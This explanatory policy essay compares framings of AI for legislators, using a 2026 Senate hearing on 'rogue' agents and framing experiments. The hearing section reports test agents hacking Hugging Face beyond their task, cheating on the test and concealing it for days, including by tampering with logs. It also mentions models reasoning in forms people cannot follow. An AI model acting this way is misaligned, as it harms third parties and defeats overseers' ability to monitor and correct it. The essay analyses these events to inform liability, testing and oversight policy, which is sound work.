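Calling AI a tool likens it to a hammer or a calculator, which does nothing until someone uses it. Calling it a product draws attention to the company that made and sold it. Calling it an agent presents it as something that acts. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) describe AI agents as "a new type of actor" and want developers to design them to obey the law. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects them to become "de facto subjects of law".

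In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that companies should treat an advanced model like any powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under an outsider's control. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026), he also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. In November, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) described AI as a transformative technology whose effects will arrive at a pace set mostly by people and organisations.

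The table shows how a legislator might answer four questions under each framing. Most of the answers are inferences that the framing makes easy, and its supporters might not endorse them.

| Framing | Who is liable? | What needs testing before release? | Is an off switch enough? | What does a clean test record mean? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, unless the tool was faulty | Whether it works when people follow the instructions | Yes, because it does nothing unless someone uses it | It works |
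| Product | The maker | Normal use and foreseeable misuse | No, the maker should also prevent defects and recall faulty versions | Testers found no defect under the conditions they tried |
| Agent | The company that put it to work, or even the agent itself | What it does when a rule stands between it and its goal | Only if it doesn't work around attempts to stop it | It behaved well while people were testing it |
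| Untrusted insider | The organisation that gave it access | How much damage it could do with that access | No, it also needs limited access and monitoring | Too little to justify removing the controls |
| Slowly absorbed technology | Whoever is liable under the existing rules for hospitals, banks and so on | How real organisations use it | No, society also needs to withstand failures | Little about its effects once millions of people use it |

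The tool framing suits the letter filter, which sorts a letter and stops. It works poorly for an agent that runs for hours without supervision, because someone who thinks of the agent as a tool has no reason to ask what it will do after a setback. The product framing rightly directs attention to the company that chose the training data and released the system. But people usually think of a defect as a failure to work, as when a brake fails, so they may not look for a system that works very well towards the wrong goal.

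The agent framing makes that problem easy to see. It can also lead people to assume, mistakenly, that the agent should take the blame and that it must have feelings.

Treating a model as an untrusted insider avoids some of the dispute about the model's goals, so the framing is useful to a committee whose members disagree about them. A bank limits which keys a new cashier holds without first deciding whether the cashier is honest, and a ministry can limit an AI agent's access in the same way.

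Comparing a model to a bank cashier can also mislead policymakers in other ways. A clean ten-year record is a good reason to trust a cashier, but a developer may update a model every few months, so the model's record may come from an earlier version with different weights. Banks also have one cashier check another's work, but two copies of the same model may share the same fault, so having one check the other is a weaker safeguard.

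The slow-absorption framing is about society rather than a particular system, so a legislator can combine it with any of the others. It usefully corrects the belief that a new ability changes every workplace within a month. But it could also mislead a legislator into thinking there is always time to respond, when an agent can break into another company's computers during a test, before any customer has adopted it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan themselves call for institutional reform and a more resilient society.

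### The Senate hearing on "rogue" AI

On 30 September 2026, a subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The hearing page from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI* (2026), lists witnesses from Apollo Research, the testing organisation METR, Georgetown University and the industrial security company Dragos.

Their main example was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports METR president Chris Painter's account. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this, including by interfering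 with logs.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Hawley telling the hearing that AI agents are "a product" and that a company which makes one recklessly should answer for the damage. This is a reasonable view about who should pay, but it doesn't help predict what the agents did, because a faulty product doesn't normally spend days concealing its fault. The word "rogue" in the hearing's title presents the systems as agents instead. Legislators can consistently use both framings if they use "product" to decide who pays and "agent" to decide what to test.

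Criminal law is harder to apply because hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident, the result "would read like a criminal indictment" (quoted in Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026).

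The substitution shows how serious the actions were, but it also implies a guilty mind, because readers assume that an employee who tampers with logs knows it is wrong. The reports on the incident don't establish that the agents knew this, so that part of the conclusion comes from the word "employee". Ohm acknowledged the problem and told senators that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws, whose drafters had human offenders in mind.

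Under the main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Johnson says nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, would not expect to bring a charge under current law.

Some lawyers are more optimistic. Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its agents might behave this way. This may go too far, since knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that a particular agent will. That general knowledge is better evidence of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a risk. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) argues that the Act already covers some reckless conduct, and that a company could be liable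 if it turned off a model's safeguards and left the model connected to outside networks. But the provision it cites applies to someone who intentionally gains access and then recklessly causes damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show who intended the access.

Civil claims are easier because many don't require intent. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company was careless and that the harm was foreseeable. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, predicts that developers will say nobody could have foreseen the exact chain of events, and argues that accepting this excuse would put the responsibility in the wrong place. The article has a point, since a shop owner who stores fireworks next to a heater can foresee a fire without knowing which firework will go off first.

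Ohm also recommended **strict liability** for developers when their agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, a company pays even if it was careful. The Hugging Face incident doesn't show whether this is a good rule. Supporters think whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, and opponents can reply that even careful companies might stop offering useful systems.

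After the hearing, Hawley introduced a bill with Senator Chris Murphy, who had once posted that ChatGPT "decided to teach itself". Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill would make both developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. 葉 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, adds that developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of hacking.

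This test deals well with the intent problem, because a court could apply it without asking what the agent wanted. But most leading models can now do some hacking, so nearly every developer should know that its agents can too. Most cases would therefore depend on which precautions are "reasonable", and Congress could help courts by listing some. Representative Lori Trahan has proposed a separate bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

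LaCasse reports that Hobbhahn asked Congress to require "embedded evaluations" as a preventive measure, in which independent researchers get the same access as employees and test a model throughout its development. The July break-in supports testing during development, since tests required only before a product went on sale would have come too late. Apollo Research sells this kind of expertise and might benefit from such a law, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

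Hobbhahn also wanted developers to keep models' written reasoning readable by humans. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways people couldn't clearly follow, Hobbhahn answered "minus 12 months". Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than plain English. Such reasoning makes detection harder, regardless of how a legislator frames the risk.

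Gallego was also concerned that the industry has no universal kill switch, according to 葉. A House bill from July would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, Baeza Garcia reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). OpenAI had launched the agents itself, so it could presumably have stopped them once it knew what they were doing. But the agents had hidden their cheating for days, and an off switch doesn't help until someone has a reason to use it. So a bill on off switches should also require monitoring and limit how long a system can run before someone checks its logs.

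The evidence from Dragos fits the slow-absorption framing best. Its senior vice president, Kurt Gaudette, told senators about an attacker who used an AI system to try thousands of passwords at a Mexican water utility. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. The attacker was misusing the AI system, but the same precaution would hinder an AI agent pursuing an unintended goal.

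Several conclusions from the hearing combine facts about the incident with a framing or some other judgement:

| Conclusion | What the facts support | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should pay for the damage | OpenAI launched the agents, and they broke into Hugging Face | A rule that makers or employers pay for such damage |
| The agents are criminals | They did things that would probably be crimes if a person did them | The assumption that software can have a guilty mind |
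| Outside testers need access during development | The break-in happened during a company's own test | The judgement that outside testing is worth its cost and the risk of leaks |
| An off switch would have prevented the break-in | The agents acted over several days | The assumption that someone would have noticed in time |
| America should not slow down | Nothing about the incident | A forecast of what China would do |

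Senators disagreed about whether China would restrain AI. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did, while Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Even a perfect explanation of machine learning would not resolve that dispute, because it is about how the Chinese government would behave.

### Experiments on framing

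The FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank, studied how to talk to the public about AI. The methods supplement to its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes research on 8,255 people in the United States, 7,867 of whom took part in three rounds of online experiments. Some participants read a short message about AI for at least 30 seconds, and others read nothing. All of them then rated how far they agreed with a series of statements.

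Two of the messages explained that people choose the training data, design the system and interpret the results. Compared with reading nothing, these messages reduced agreement with the idea that AI doesn't need humans by 4.4% and 6.2%, though only one of the differences was statistically significant. Other messages, including metaphors such as an echo or an amplifier, changed people's answers about bias by roughly 2% to 7%. Because the comparison group read nothing, some of the effect may come from thinking about AI for half a minute, whatever the message.

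The messages about human involvement could also strengthen the belief that AI is "programmed". They mention people who program the AI and others who "ensure it is working as designed", which suggests a complete design exists to check it against. None of the statements participants rated would have revealed this mistake.

FrameWorks Institute's accompanying brief, which has the same title, recommends telling people that AI doesn't have human-like consciousness. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure participants who had said that AI might take over society. FrameWorks counts this as a success because it sees the idea that AI is an existential threat as something to correct. But an AI system doesn't need consciousness to pursue a learned goal, so the participants appear to have accepted a bad argument. The study can't show whether their view of the size of the risk became more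 or less accurate.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) separates autonomy (governing oneself) from sentience (being able to feel), two ideas that the agent framing tends to combine. In four experiments, 2,702 American adults read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant. In the first experiment, some read that Corion could turn itself on and change its own goals, and others read that it couldn't.

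Participants who read that Corion was autonomous saw AI in general as more harmful, by about half a point on a seven-point scale. They also rated Corion's capacity for feelings about 30 points higher out of 100, although the description of its autonomy didn't mention feelings. In two later experiments, participants read about both its autonomy and its capacity for feelings, for example that it was autonomous but felt nothing. Autonomy then had only a small effect on how sentient Corion seemed. An adviser who tells a legislator that an agent can act on its own should therefore add at once that this is not evidence of feelings.

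Autonomy did not change support for banning advanced AI in any of the experiments. Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in another and made no difference in the largest. One of the three questions about bans concerned "AI-enhanced humans", which has little to do with an office assistant. Questions about testing or liability might have produced different results.

Both projects studied the public and mostly measured opinions. Neither shows whether any framing helps legislators predict what an AI system will do.

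### Questions that don't presume how large the risk is

To compare framings fairly, researchers need questions with the same correct answer for someone who thinks alignment risk is tiny and someone who thinks it is enormous. FrameWorks asked people whether AI "can develop a consciousness" and treated agreement as a misconception. Experts disagree about that, so the question partly measures which experts a person believes. The following questions avoid this problem:

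| Question | Best answer | Framing that might lead to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| An agent has no feelings. Does that alone show that it won't try to get round a rule that blocks its task? | No | Tool |
| An agent hid its mistakes from its testers. Does that alone show that it wanted to harm them? | No, hiding mistakes may have earned a better score | Agent |
| A court orders a developer to pay for damage that its agent caused. Does that show that the developer intended the damage? | No, many civil claims don't require intent | Product |
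| An operator can shut down an agent within a minute of an alarm. What else does a minister need to know to judge how much damage it could do? | How long it could act before the alarm, and what it has access to | Tool |
| A model worked safely in a ministry for two years. The developer has now retrained it. Does the old record settle whether the new version is safe? | No, the new version needs tests of its own | Untrusted insider |
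| Most hospitals will take ten years to adopt a new AI system. Does that show that it can't cause serious harm this year? | No, one user or one test may be enough | Slowly absorbed technology |

An alarmed respondent would tend to get the question about hidden mistakes wrong, and a complacent one would tend to get most of the others wrong. Researchers should therefore add more questions that catch exaggeration, such as whether an agent with no network connection and no tools can copy itself to another company's computers just because it is very capable.

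Before using the questions, researchers could give them to two groups of machine learning experts, one that considers alignment risk serious and one that considers it slight. If 95% of the worried experts choose the "best" answer to a question but only 60% of the sceptics do, the question is probably measuring opinion, and the researchers should rewrite or drop it. They could then randomly assign councillors to briefings that use different framings and compare the councillors' scores. They should also ask each councillor how large they think the risk is, but leave that answer out of the score.
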